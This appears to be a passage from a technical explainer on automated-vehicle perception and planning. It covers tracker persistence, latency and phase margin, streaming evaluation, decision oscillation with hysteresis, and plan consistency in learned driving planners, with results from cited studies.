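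These percentages depend on the tracker and the controllers, which the researchers kept simple. A tracker that coasts for half a second, like the nighttime highway tracker, could have bridged the shortest of these gaps. The simulation is therefore better evidence for how the failure happens than for how often it would happen in a production car.

### Longer memory and its costs

A tracker can bridge gaps in detection by keeping tracks alive for longer. If misses are independent, a few frames are enough, since only one gap in 400 would reach three frames at a 5% miss rate. With a persistence of 0.9, about two thirds of gaps reach five frames and 14% reach twenty. To bridge 99% of them, the tracker would have to keep a track for about 4.5 seconds without a detection. In that time the woman could walk more than six metres, stop, or turn back, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 62 metres.

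Longer memory also preserves ghost tracks, which belong to no real object or to one that has left, and the car may brake or swerve for them. *RobMOT* (2024) explains that a short limit on memory drops objects during a long occlusion, while a long one keeps ghost tracks. Its tracker deletes a track when the uncertainty in its position exceeds four metres in either direction, rather than after a fixed number of frames. In the example of the crossing woman, the velocity uncertainty after three detections is about five times that after ten, so a poorly observed track would reach the four-metre limit much sooner. This is sensible because false tracks tend to have few detections.

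Some trackers make better use of low-scoring detections. According to *TrackShield*, ByteTrack first matches tracks with high-scoring detections, then tries to match the remaining active tracks with low-scoring ones. If the pedestrian's score dips from 0.52 to 0.48, the low-scoring detection can keep her track going. A similar rule in another tracker, SimpleTrack, reduces the number of times an object's identity changes, according to *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024). This approach handles flicker around a threshold well but cannot help when the detector produces no detection. ByteTrack also needs a high-scoring detection to revive a track that has already become "lost".

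A tracker can also repair a reset afterwards. The one in *Fully Distributed Multi-View 3D Tracking in Real-Time* (2026) keeps predicting the path of a lost object. If a newly confirmed track matches that path, it inherits the old track's identity and history. The woman's new track would then not have to start at zero velocity, but a wrong match would give it another person's identity and history.

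Starting a track involves the opposite trade-off. A stricter M of N rule removes more false alarms but delays the reporting of every real object. In *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) suppress tracks until they are more than ten frames long, and acknowledge that real objects go unreported until then. A car at 50 km/h travels seven metres in the half-second minimum of the nighttime highway tracker.

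The benefit of waiting also depends on how persistent false detections are. If a false detection appears at some spot in 5% of frames, it appears in three given frames in a row about once in 8,000 times when frames are independent, but about once in 25 times when it persists from one frame to the next with probability 0.9.

Shortening the wait is also risky, because the vehicle can brake for obstacles that aren't there. In the simulation by Ganiuly and colleagues, phantom obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in 72.6% of those cases the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Requiring 0.3 seconds of continuous detection would have prevented most of this braking, but would also have delayed the response to a real obstacle that had just appeared.

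Engineers can instead put the memory into the detector to give the tracker steadier input. Yu and colleagues did this for occupancy networks, which divide the space around the car into small cubes and predict what fills each one. Their add-on combines features from earlier frames with the current one, and it made moving objects more consistent over time on two benchmarks. It needs only about 0.01 seconds and 105 megabytes of extra memory per frame, though some earlier designs that use history need much more time and memory. Yu and colleagues also warn that older frames can add noise to the current output, particularly where objects are moving.

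## How does delay make a correct perception unsafe?

A detection describes the world as it was when the sensor took its measurement. By the time the car acts on it, the car and the people around it have moved. This delay, called latency, can make a detection dangerous even if its label and position were exactly right for its frame.

### Where the time goes

Developers often quote a network's inference time, the time it takes to process one input, but this can be a small part of the latency. Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, timed every step in a miniature car that sends camera images over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, where a neural network chooses the steering and speed. The table gives their results in milliseconds (ms) for 528 frames recorded while the network was driving.

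| Step | Median (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Image travels from camera to computer | 27.4 | 30.6 |
| Computer decodes the image | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Image waits for the network | 13.0 | 26.3 |
| Inference | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Command travels back to the car | 3.4 | 65.6 |
| Car passes the command to its motors | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Whole chain | 59.5 | 118.7 |

Inference takes about 4% of the median total delay. That total excludes the image's exposure time, which the camera's timestamp does not cover. When Couto and colleagues pointed the camera at a clock on a screen, the first step appeared to take 65 ms instead of 27 ms, although the screen's own delay explains part of the difference.

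Inference accounts for more of the delay in large models, but the other steps still matter. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, ran several driving models on a full-size car. One of them, DriveVA, needed 1.03 seconds for inference, but its plan was ready only 1.50 seconds after its newest image. Converting images, publishing the result and waiting for the next frame took the other 0.47 seconds. The car then uses each plan until the next one arrives. If that takes another 1.5 seconds, the newest image behind the plan in use is 2.25 seconds old on average, which fits the median age of 2.26 seconds that the researchers measured.

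Engineers set a latency budget, a time limit for the whole chain that they divide among its steps. Huang and colleagues allowed 1.2 seconds from image to finished plan. Five of six models met this limit on inference time alone, but only three met it on the 95th-percentile time for the whole chain. Those three completed 14 of 15 trips on a 143-metre route. Two models that missed the limit, DriveVA and ReCogDrive, completed none of their ten trips. Latency was probably not the only reason they failed, since ReCogDrive missed the limit by just 4 ms.

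### Out-of-date positions

An object's reported position is out of date by its speed relative to the car multiplied by the latency. At a relative speed of 20 metres a second, 0.15 seconds of latency gives an error of 3 metres. The same product appears in the stopping distance, as Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, write it:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\tau,$$

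where $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ its maximum deceleration and $\tau$ the latency. For a latency budget, this means that a tolerance of one metre at 20 metres a second allows only 50 ms, unless the software corrects for the movement.

Turning adds a sideways error. If the car turns at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) a second, its heading changes by 1.7 degrees in 0.15 seconds. Software that combines the old image with the new heading would place a pedestrian who is 40 metres ahead about 1.2 metres to one side of their true position.

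The right decision can also change during a delay. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists questions that a car might send to a remote human operator, such as whether a gap in traffic is large enough for a left turn. The right answer may change from "go" to "wait" before the reply reaches the car.

### Why a delayed loop oscillates

Suppose a lane-keeping system moves the car towards the middle of the lane at a sideways speed proportional to its offset, 1 metre a second for an offset of 50 centimetres. If $y$ is the offset, then

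$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -2\,y(t-\tau).$$

When perception has no delay, the car's sideways speed falls as it nears the middle, and it never crosses it. With a delay, the car's sideways speed still matches an earlier, larger offset, so it overshoots. The correction from the other side also comes late, and the car swings back and forth.

The phase margin measures how close a loop is to swinging indefinitely. When the car's offset rises and falls in a regular wave, the corrections form a wave too, and their effect on the offset lags behind. If the lag reaches 180 degrees, half a cycle, the corrections push the car outwards when they should push it back. The swing then sustains itself if the effect of the corrections is as large as the original offset. The frequency at which the two are equal is called the crossover frequency, $\omega_c$. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could tolerate at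 this frequency before reaching 180 degrees.

Delay uses up the margin in proportion to the crossover frequency:

$$\text{margin lost} = \omega_c\,\tau \times \frac{180^\circ}{\pi}.$$

In the example, $\omega_c$ is 2 radians a second, or one full swing every 3.1 seconds. A delay of 0.3 seconds adds $0.6$ radians of phase lag, about 34 degrees. The next table shows the effect on a car that is 50 centimetres off-centre when the system switches on.

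| Delay (s) | Phase margin | First overshoot | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | None | Settles smoothly |
| 0.3 | 56° | 6 cm | Swings die out quickly |
| 0.6 | 21° | 35 cm | Swings die out slowly |
| 0.9 | −13° | 65 cm | Swings grow |

The swings stop dying out at a delay of about 0.79 seconds. A real car would usually reach this point at a shorter delay, because steering changes its heading before its position, which adds lag even without any delay. A system that corrects more aggressively has a higher crossover frequency and tolerates less delay.

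### Scoring late outputs

Ordinary benchmarks compare each output with the frame it came from, however long the detector took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) proposed to compare it with the world at the moment the output becomes available. The recording plays at normal speed, and at every moment the evaluator scores the latest finished output against the objects' current positions. In notation adapted from *Chanakya* (2021), a later paper on the problem, let $s_i$ be the time at which the detector finishes frame $i$. The output that counts at time $t$ is

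$$f(x_{\varphi(t)}), \qquad \varphi(t) = \text{the latest } i \text{ with } s_i \le t.$$

Suppose a detector needs 0.25 seconds to locate a bicycle 1.8 metres long that is crossing the road at 5 metres a second. Even if the box fits the bicycle perfectly in the sensor data, it is 1.25 metres behind the bicycle by the time it arrives. The overlap between this box and one around the bicycle's current position is 18% of the area the two cover together. Many benchmarks require 50% for a match, so the box would count as both a miss and a false detection. If the detector needed 0.05 seconds, the overlap would be 76%.

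Streaming evaluation can change which detector is best. A large network may lose more to delay than it gains in accuracy, and *Towards Streaming Perception* reports a "sweet spot" between speed and accuracy. Adding processors may help only a little. *Chanakya* reports that moving a detector from one graphics processor to a simulated unlimited number raised its streaming score only from 13.9 to 15.7, because extra processors let the system handle more frames at once but do not finish any single frame sooner.

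A detector can produce more current results by waiting before it starts on a frame. If frames arrive every 100 ms and processing takes 180 ms, the detector finishes its first frame at 180 ms, when the newest frame is already 80 ms old. If it starts on that frame immediately, the result will be 260 ms old when it is ready, compared with 180 ms if it waits 20 ms for the next frame.

These scores still come from recordings, so a late detection lowers the score but never causes a crash.

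### Driving with added delay

Many simulators pause the traffic while the driving software computes. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this prevents Bench2Drive, a widely used set of driving tests in the CARLA simulator, from modeling latency realistically. To study delay, researchers have to add it deliberately.

Weng and Yun tested the effect of delay on a network that turns single camera images directly into driving commands. They ran each version of the network on four urban routes in the CARLA simulator with three levels of traffic, for a total of 12 runs per version at each delay. With delays of up to 100 ms, each version completed at least 92% of its runs and collided in at most 25%. Collisions rose sharply at 150 ms, and at 200 ms each version completed at most 8% of its runs and collided in at least 83%.

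The 150 ms threshold reflects both latency and less frequent commands, because Weng and Yun lengthened the time between commands to match any delay of 100 ms or more. At 150 ms, each command was based on an image that was 150 ms old when the command took effect and 225 ms old on average while it was in force. The sudden rise resembles a control loop running out of phase margin, but the researchers counted collisions and completed routes, not steering oscillations. Late reactions to traffic could have caused some of the rise.

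In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a more gradual decline in driving score with a different driving system on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. The simulated traffic kept moving during the delay before each command took effect. The score, out of 100, combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

| Added delay (ms) | Driving score | Successful routes |
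|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.3 | 56.4% |
| 100 | 75.6 | 52.1% |
| 500 | 50.2 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 0.9% |

Couto and colleagues found no threshold in a simulated copy of their miniature car. With a delay of 300 ms, it still completed all four routes, though its average distance from the ideal line on the hardest route grew from 2.5 to about 11 centimetres. The real car drives at 0.15 metres a second, so it covers only 4.5 centimetres in 300 ms. A car driving at 20 metres a second would cover 6 metres in that time.

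More delay can make a car harder to control even when its top speed stays the same. Huang and colleagues drove a full-size car at up to 4 metres a second and delayed the plans from a model called LTF. With one second of added delay, the car completed all three trips. The plan in use was typically 2.3 seconds old, and the car could have travelled 9 metres in that time. With two seconds added, the safety driver had to take over on both trips. The fastest steering movements rose from 25 degrees a second with no added delay to 40 with one second and 80 with two. This is what one would expect from a control loop losing phase margin, although there were only a few trips at each setting.

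LTF tolerated so much delay partly because it plans a path several seconds long, and a controller kept steering the car along that path using the car's current position. The roads were also quiet. Weng and Yun's network produced single commands in simulated traffic, so an old command continued until the next one took effect. A latency limit measured on one system is therefore a poor guide to another system's limit unless the two match in speed, traffic and how they use late outputs.

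*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested much longer delays in a real Toyota Corolla. General-purpose models that accept text and images drove it around a 127-metre cone course in a car park. Each command ran for a set time, and the car kept moving while the model worked out the next one. The median time from a model's previous action to its next driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. With Astra, the car typically drove about 4 metres between taking a camera image and accepting the command based on it.

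Only Astra finished the course, on its second attempt. It had reduced its speed from 0.7–1.5 to 0.5–0.8 metres a second and requested 33 observations instead of 13, so the car travelled less far on old information. Fable's best attempt ended at 45% of the course, after it ordered a gentle right turn when its last image was 20 seconds old. Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first turn, where the models had misread which side of a line of cones the lane was on, so delay was not the main problem for every model. Each model had only one trial, with up to three attempts in the same conversation.

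In an earlier version of the test, the models chose a path instead of a steering command, and in one run the car moved 2.4 metres while the model was planning. The turn had been valid for the image, but the software rejected it because the car was no longer lined up with the start of the path. Ramabadran and colleagues first shifted the path to the car's new position, which stopped the rejections but hid the delay from the model. In the final version, every reply includes the age of the model's image.

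### Slow planning with fast control

Many systems now run a large model at a low rate and a small controller at a high rate. Until the large model produces its next plan, the controller can compare the old plan with the car's current position and speed and correct the steering many times, instead of repeating the last command.

In *Beyond Planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how delay affects a driving system called DIVA. On 52 difficult Bench2Drive routes, they slowed perception to as few as five updates a second and added 0.1 seconds of latency. The driving score fell sharply at the slowest rate when the car held each command until the next update, but it hardly changed when the controller recalculated the command 20 times a second from the stored perception results.

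Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast in simulation. A car driven by the SimLingo model collided on 80 to 90% of routes when the model had a 500 ms deadline and the car repeated its last command whenever a plan was late. In another test, they froze the camera image in random bursts of up to one or three seconds but kept the speed and position up to date, and collisions stayed near the normal rate. Random bursts will often fall when nothing important is changing, so this doesn't show that a car can safely ignore its camera for three seconds.

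Faster control can improve driving, but it leaves some problems unsolved. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network to LMDrive, a large language-based driving model. The large model updates its summary of the scene five times a second, and the small network combines this summary with the current image 20 times a second. Average route completion rose to 94%, from 37% with the original LMDrive, which computed only ten commands a second and repeated each one.

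Most of this gain came from the new network, which reached 82% at ten commands a second in a single set of runs. Doubling the rate added the remaining 12 percentage points and cut red-light violations by a third. But collisions with vehicles rose from 3.2 per kilometre with the original system to 11.2 with the new one at the higher rate. Fresh commands helped the car follow its route, but it had not learned to deal safely with the traffic along it.

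### When the delay varies

A low median latency can hide occasional long delays. In Couto and colleagues' miniature car, a command usually took 3.4 ms to travel back over Wi-Fi, but the slowest took 235 ms. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes saving time by skipping a driving model's inference on most steps. With one model, the median latency fell from 171 to 107 ms, but the mean rose from 139 to 155 ms, partly because periodic updates of the model's large vision-language component were slow.

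Latency also depends on the computer's workload. On Huang and colleagues' car, three of five models exceeded the 1.2-second limit under the normal load of the car's other software. Li and colleagues explain that the original LMDrive instead slows down because it reprocesses its whole visual history at every step. Its time per step grows from 59 ms with ten stored frames to 169 ms with a hundred, an increase that a short test at the start of a drive would miss.

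Irregular timing can also distort a tracker's velocity estimates. Couto and colleagues set their recording system to ten frames a second but got fewer than eight. If a tracker assumed 0.1 seconds between frames when the real interval was 0.13, a woman walking at 1.4 metres a second would appear to walk at 1.8, even if every detection was perfect. The tracker can avoid this error by using the time when the camera took each image.

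For longer gaps, the miniature car has a watchdog timer that sets the target speed to zero if no new command arrives for 500 ms. Safety standards likewise limit how long a car may tolerate a fault. The 500 ms limit suits the miniature car, which moves 7.5 centimetres in that time, but a full-size car at 20 metres a second would travel 10 metres before the timer ran out.

### Can prediction make up for the delay?

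Software can use an image's age to estimate where everything is now. This works well when correcting for the car's own movement, which its sensors measure directly. DIVA shifts and rotates its stored route to match how far the car has travelled and turned since the image was taken. For stationary objects, an accurate correction completely removes the position error caused by the delay.

Other road users are harder to predict. The simplest method multiplies an object's estimated velocity by the delay. If a car ahead suddenly brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the remaining error is

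$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 \times \tau^2,$$

or 9 centimetres after 0.15 seconds, 1 metre after half a second and 4 metres after a full second. Prediction can therefore correct most of a short delay, but its errors grow quickly as the delay gets longer.

Compensating for delay by predicting motion depends on a good velocity estimate. With a latency of half a second, a woman crossing the road is 70 centimetres past her detected position. If a flickering detection has just made the tracker restart her track at zero velocity, the prediction leaves her at that old position.

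A detector can also learn to predict where objects will be in the next frame, as *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) describes. This cancels the delay as long as each frame takes less than one frame interval to process. *DaDe* (2022) points out that this detector can fail badly when processing takes longer, because it can only predict one frame ahead. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes this difficulty in its tests by evaluating detectors under random latencies.

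SWIFT handles longer delays by training its large, slow network to predict two seconds ahead, which covers both the network's computing time and the wait for its next update. A small network adds the current camera images at every step. In tests on recorded drives, SWIFT had a planning score of 90.9 out of 100 when the slow network's information was 1.5 seconds old. A version trained to predict only one second ahead scored 89.2.

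The current images mattered much more in sudden situations. When Wang, Yang and colleagues removed them in simulation, the success rate in emergency-braking scenarios fell from 88% to 62%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the network had learned to rely on the missing input, but we would also expect a drop if the slow network cannot anticipate sudden events.

Adding prediction to an existing system can fail outright. Huang and colleagues tried three add-ons that let a car keep driving while its model was planning. Two failed before completing a route, and the third covered 7% of the route length on average and collided every time. They also argue mathematically that further training cannot remove the harm caused by delay, because a model can learn to extrapolate what is predictable but has no information about what happened after its last image.

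Prediction can still support cautious decisions when the future is uncertain. Xie and colleagues show the remote operator a map of how the collision risk in each place grows as the reply is delayed. In simulation, this made the collision rate up to nine times lower than with a system that ignored latency. But if a child runs out from behind a parked van just after the camera takes its image, a forecast based on that image can at most allow for the possibility. At 20 metres a second, a car with a latency of half a second travels 10 metres before it starts to brake for the child.

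## Why do automated vehicles switch back and forth between decisions?

Too much delay can make a car oscillate around a single target, but a car can also switch between two targets even when there is no delay. Suppose it comes up behind a parked van, and stopping and steering around the van are about equally good plans. If the planner compares them afresh in every planning cycle, small errors in perception determine which one it chooses, and its choice may change several times a second.

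This decision oscillation arises when two options have nearly equal costs, the cost estimates are noisy, the planner replans often, and no rule favours the current choice. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) lists much the same conditions for mobile robots and adds that the noise need not come from the sensors. A near tie can also flip because of rounding errors, the order in which a search program stores its candidates, or an energy-saving weight that drifts as the battery runs down.

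### How often does the choice flip?

Let $\delta$ be the true advantage of the alternative over the current choice, and let the estimate of this advantage have a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. With hysteresis, the planner switches only if the estimated advantage exceeds a margin $m$. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are independent from cycle to cycle, the probability of switching in any one cycle is

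$$P(\text{switch}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{m-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With equal costs and no margin, this is one half. At ten planning cycles a second, the choice flips five times a second. A margin of two standard deviations reduces the probability to 2.3%, or about 0.2 flips a second.

The margin also delays switches that the car should make. The last column of the table shows the average wait when the alternative suddenly becomes better by two standard deviations.

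| Margin | Flips per second at equal costs | Average wait for a justified switch (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.10 |
| 1σ | 1.6 | 0.12 |
| 2σ | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 3σ | 0.013 | 0.63 |
| 4σ | 0.0003 | 4.4 |

The first two standard deviations of margin cost very little, and the fourth costs almost four seconds.

Real perception errors often persist over several frames. If the correlation between successive errors is 0.9, a planner without a margin flips only 1.4 times a second. Each choice then lasts 0.7 seconds on average, which is long enough for the car to start acting on it, so slower flipping isn't necessarily safer. Very fast flipping is dangerous because a car can't follow a path that changes every 0.2 seconds, so it roughly follows the average of the two paths. If one path passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the average leads straight into it.

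Averaging the cost estimates over several cycles is another remedy, but it adds delay. An average over four cycles halves the noise if the errors are independent, but removes only about 6% of it if they have a correlation of 0.9.

### A catalogue of indecision

Howard describes a range of related behaviours in a simulated robot that looks for food on a small grid with walls. Many of their names come from psychology. The table lists the ten that he illustrates in most detail, with signs that a monitoring program could look for.

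| Type | What the robot does | Measurable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Action flip-flop | Alternates between two first steps | Changes of first step |
| Plan churn | Keeps rewriting the start of its path | Share of the path that each replan edits |
| Perseveration loop | Cycles through two or three places | Repeating positions |
| Paralysis | Plans but never moves | Many planning cycles, no moves |
| Hypervigilance | Pauses at every near tie to plan again | High ratio of planning to movement |
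| Futile search | Wanders without getting closer | Little progress, more energy used than predicted |
| Belief incoherence | Follows two planners that disagree | Share of cycles with different first steps |
| Tie-break thrash | Flips between equal ways round an obstacle | Changes of first step during a near tie |
| Corridor thrashing | Turns back at the mouth of two long passages | Changes of passage |
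| Optimality compulsion | Replaces a good path for gains under 1% | Many replans, tiny improvements |

Howard also lists metric mismatch, policy oscillation and variants that arise when the robot sees only part of the map. Flip-flop, tie-break thrash and corridor thrashing have the same mechanism and differ mainly in the layout of the map. The grid examples show how each behaviour can arise, but not how common it is in vehicles.

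The distinctions matter most when choosing a remedy. Howard proposes short periods of commitment, a margin for switching (hysteresis), smoothing, and clear rules for settling disagreements between planners. A margin would stop flip-flop but could make paralysis worse. In Howard's example of paralysis, two routes are nearly equal and the planner slightly penalizes changes in speed. In every cycle, waiting a little longer scores slightly better than setting off on either route, so the robot never leaves. A margin that treats "wait" as the current choice would have the same effect on a car at a junction.

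### Loops that need no noise

A planner can get stuck in a loop even with perfect sensors. In Howard's smallest example, every place on the map has a "fear" value, and the robot always moves to the neighbouring place with the lowest value. Place A has a value of 0.1, its neighbour B has 0.3, and A's other neighbours have 0.9. The robot therefore moves from A to B. B's other neighbours have 0.4, so the robot returns to A and repeats the two moves forever. A penalty of more than 0.3 for undoing the last move would break this loop.

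Such a penalty does not prevent longer loops. Howard describes a drive in the Czech Republic where closures forced the driver off the motorway and the satnav kept directing the car back to the closed section. Its route calculation never included the closures, so it produced the same route every time rather than switching between options.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains how similar loops arise in networks that learn by imitating people. The study used robot arms, but the explanation applies to any learned planner with a short memory. Suppose a demonstrator holds still for ten steps before a delicate movement. All the images from the pause look alike, so a network that receives only the latest two cannot distinguish the start of the pause from its end. Both "wait" and "move" fit its training data, a problem the paper calls hidden-state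 aliasing.

If the network had a one in ten chance of moving at each step, it would wait more than 30 steps only 4% of the time. Real networks wait that long more often because they don't reproduce the full range of choices in their training data. Researchers found that once a network repeats a cycle, it is likely to repeat it many times.

Two demonstrations can also combine into a loop that neither contains. If one leads from position A to position B and the other leads from B back to A, the network may alternate between them endlessly. In the simulations, a robot arm kept lining up a table leg without inserting it. Another arm alternated between pushing a block to the right and moving around it to push it upwards until time ran out.

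Robots often avoid these loops by carrying out several planned actions before they look again. If the loop is shorter than this sequence, the robot passes the ambiguous point without replanning there. For a longer loop, a robot that carries out $T$ actions at a time has roughly a $1/T$ chance of replanning at each ambiguous point.

To test this explanation, Zeng and colleagues replaced the human demonstrators with programs whose actions depended only on what the network could also observe. In all four simulated tasks, the network did best when it replanned at every step or nearly every step. When they added human-like pauses and repeated movements to one of the programs, the network again did best with a longer sequence of actions. The amount of training data also mattered, since with only 100 demonstrations, even a network that imitated the fully predictable program did best with four actions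 at a time.

A longer memory removes the ambiguity itself. The next table shows real robot arms' success rates on two tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a small bag.

| Task | Images in memory | Replans every 2 actions | Replans every 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 80% |
| Paper slip | 8 | 85% | 55% |

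With eight images in memory, the robot no longer needed to commit and could react quickly when a pill fell out. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the difference between 90% and 75% could be chance, but the pattern is the same in both tasks. More memory isn't always better, because the best result with twelve images was 75% in each task.

How far back the memory reaches also matters. For *IntentVLA*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 12 simulated tasks in which the same view can call for different actions. For example, a robot holding a slice of bread may have to put it in a pan or back on a plate, depending on what it has just done. A network given only the current image succeeded in 9.0% of trials. Adding the last four images raised this only to 10.4%, while adding four images spread over the last sixteen raised it to 28.1%. The researchers' own design, which processes recent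 images in a separate network, reached 45.8%. A car edging forward at a junction faces a similar ambiguity, since one image does not show whether it has been waiting for a second or a minute.

### Switching between operating modes

Automated vehicles also switch between operating modes, such as normal driving and a fallback that stops the car when something is wrong. If the software enters the fallback whenever a perception check fails and leaves it as soon as the check passes, the vehicle switches modes every time the check's result changes.

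A minimum dwell time, which keeps the car in each mode for at least a set period, limits this flicker. Engineers can also make it harder to leave the fallback than to enter it. Suppose the car resumes driving only after 20 successful checks in a row, which takes at least two seconds at ten checks a second. If 5% of checks fail at random, the car waits 3.6 seconds on average. If 20% fail, it waits 43 seconds on average, so a rule meant to limit flicker can cause long standstills.

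Control theory gives another reason for a dwell time. Two modes may each be stable, which means that disturbances die out, and yet switching between them can make a disturbance grow. Suppose a car has a gentle and a firm steering mode that both return it to the middle of its lane. If $y$ is the car's offset in metres, its sideways acceleration is

$$\ddot y = -k\,y - 0.2\,\dot y,$$

with $k = 1$ in the gentle mode and $k = 4$ in the firm one. In the gentle mode, each swing is 27% smaller than the last, and in the firm mode 15% smaller.

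Suppose the car is in the firm mode whenever it moves towards the middle and in the gentle mode whenever it moves away. The firm mode makes the car move sideways quickly, and the gentle mode is slow to stop that motion on the other side. Each swing is 59% larger than the last, so an offset of 20 centimetres grows to 81 centimetres in three swings, or about seven seconds.

A long enough dwell time prevents this growth whatever the timing of the switches. To see why, measure the size of a swing by

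$$E = \sqrt{(\dot y + 0.1\,y)^2 + (k-0.01)\,y^2}.$$

In both modes, $E$ shrinks by a factor of $e^{-0.1t}$ over $t$ seconds. A switch to the firm mode can multiply it by at most 2.01, and a switch to the gentle mode never increases it. If the car stays in each mode for at least $T$ seconds, a full round of two switches therefore multiplies $E$ by at most

$$2.01 \times e^{-0.2\,T},$$

which is below 1 if $T$ is at least 3.5 seconds.

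At 20 metres a second, a car travels 70 metres in that time, which may be far too long to stay in the wrong mode. Engineers can avoid the problem by designing both modes to shrink the same measure of error. The car can then switch at any time without making the swings grow.

### Keeping successive plans alike

Many learned planners produce several candidate paths in each cycle and follow the one with the highest score. When two scores are close, the planned path can jump from one cycle to the next. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner called MomAD that uses the previous plan as a guide.

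MomAD produces 18 candidate paths, six for each of the commands left, right and straight on. After correcting for the car's movement since the last cycle, it finds the candidate closest to the previous path by the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between any point on one path and the nearest point on the other. It combines the network's internal description of this candidate with those from the previous cycle and generates new candidates from the result. The car follows the one with the highest score, so the old plan influences the new one but does not determine it.

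The researchers also introduced a metric called trajectory prediction consistency (TPC):

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i \big(T_t(i) - T_{t-1}(i)\big)^2 M(i)}.$$

Here $T_t(i)$ and $T_{t-1}(i)$ are the positions that the current and previous plans give for the same future moment, $M(i)$ leaves out moments that only one plan covers, and $N$ is the number of paths in the test set. A lower value means successive plans differ less.

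The next table compares MomAD with SparseDrive, the planner it builds on, on recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. A "collision" here means that a planned path overlaps the recorded position of another road user.

| Recordings | Plan length | TPC, SparseDrive → MomAD (m) | Collisions, SparseDrive → MomAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 s | 0.85 → 0.78 | 0.18% → 0.22% |
| Turns only | 3 s | 1.33 → 1.05 | 0.98% → 0.79% |
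| Turns only | 6 s | 2.90 → 1.93 | 2.57% → 2.31% |

The plans clearly became more consistent, especially on turns. The evidence that collisions fell is weaker. The paper's abstract reports a 26% reduction in collisions on turns, but the results show that the rate fell by 0.26 percentage points, a relative drop of about 10%. The turning set has only 680 samples, so this amounts to roughly two fewer planned paths with collisions.

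MomAD also includes a training step that makes it less sensitive to noisy perception. On turns, adding only this step left average TPC unchanged at 0.79 metres, while adding only the memory of the previous plan reduced it to 0.65, so the improvement in consistency comes from the memory.

In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive's 220 simulated routes, the success rate rose from 16.7% to 18.1%, or about three more routes, and a score for smooth driving rose from 48.6 to 51.2. Both gains are modest but in the expected direction.

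TPC is limited as a safety metric because a car that never changed its plan would get a perfect score of zero, even if that plan led to a crash. TPC also summarises a whole dataset, so a few dangerous jumps can go unnoticed among thousands of steady plans.

### When the old plan is out of date

A previous plan is a prediction that may be wrong by the time the planner reuses it. This is most likely when the car brakes, stops or sets off again. The old path may still follow the right lane but assume the wrong speed. *Not All History Helps* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which MomAD keeps following such a plan and its path overlaps with another vehicle after six seconds.

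The StableDrive paper traces the problem to how MomAD weights past candidates. The weights always add up to one, so MomAD can weight one candidate above another but has no explicit way to reject them all. StableDrive reduces the influence of each past candidate according to its past score. A learned step then combines what remains of them with the current situation and controls how much influence they have. StableDrive clears the memory if the previous frame is missing or comes from another scene.

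Liu and colleagues tested both planners on 189 moments of braking, stopping, accelerating or setting off, taken from recorded drives. The average collision rate over plans of one to six seconds fell from 3.08% with MomAD to 1.49% with StableDrive. A version with only the selective memory added averaged about 1.96%, so that change accounts for much of the improvement. The rest came from extra training on changes of speed and from averaging the parameters of two trained networks. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because there were so few test moments.

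Their results also show that more consistent plans aren't always safer. In these moments, a version with the extra training had a TPC of 1.24 metres for six-second plans and a collision rate of 5.29%. The final version had nearly the same TPC, 1.25 metres, but a collision rate of 4.23%.

Using more past plans did not help either. On the full nuScenes validation set, the average collision rate was 0.66% when StableDrive used one past cycle, 0.83% with two and 0.87% with four. A longer memory did improve performance in the robot experiments, but those robots stored images, which record what happened, while StableDrive stores its own predictions, which can be wrong from the start.

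### Stating a decision and keeping to it

Some driving models output a decision in words along with each planned path. This decision could serve as a commitment, but only if the car acts on it. In one simulated scene, one such model, MindDrive, output a decision to keep a slow or moderate speed while its planned path accelerated, and the car hit a pedestrian. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) found in *Commit2Drive* that MindDrive's stated speed decision contradicted its own plan in 83.5% of frames on Bench2Drive.

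The model Commit2Drive chooses to stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, and adds a target such as "stop within 16 metres". Its training also includes examples of the alternative decisions in the same scene, so it learns to make the planned path depend on the decision. On ten test routes, the path contradicted the decision in only 1.8% of frames. In a similar test, the rate was 2% with the alternatives in training and 25% without them.

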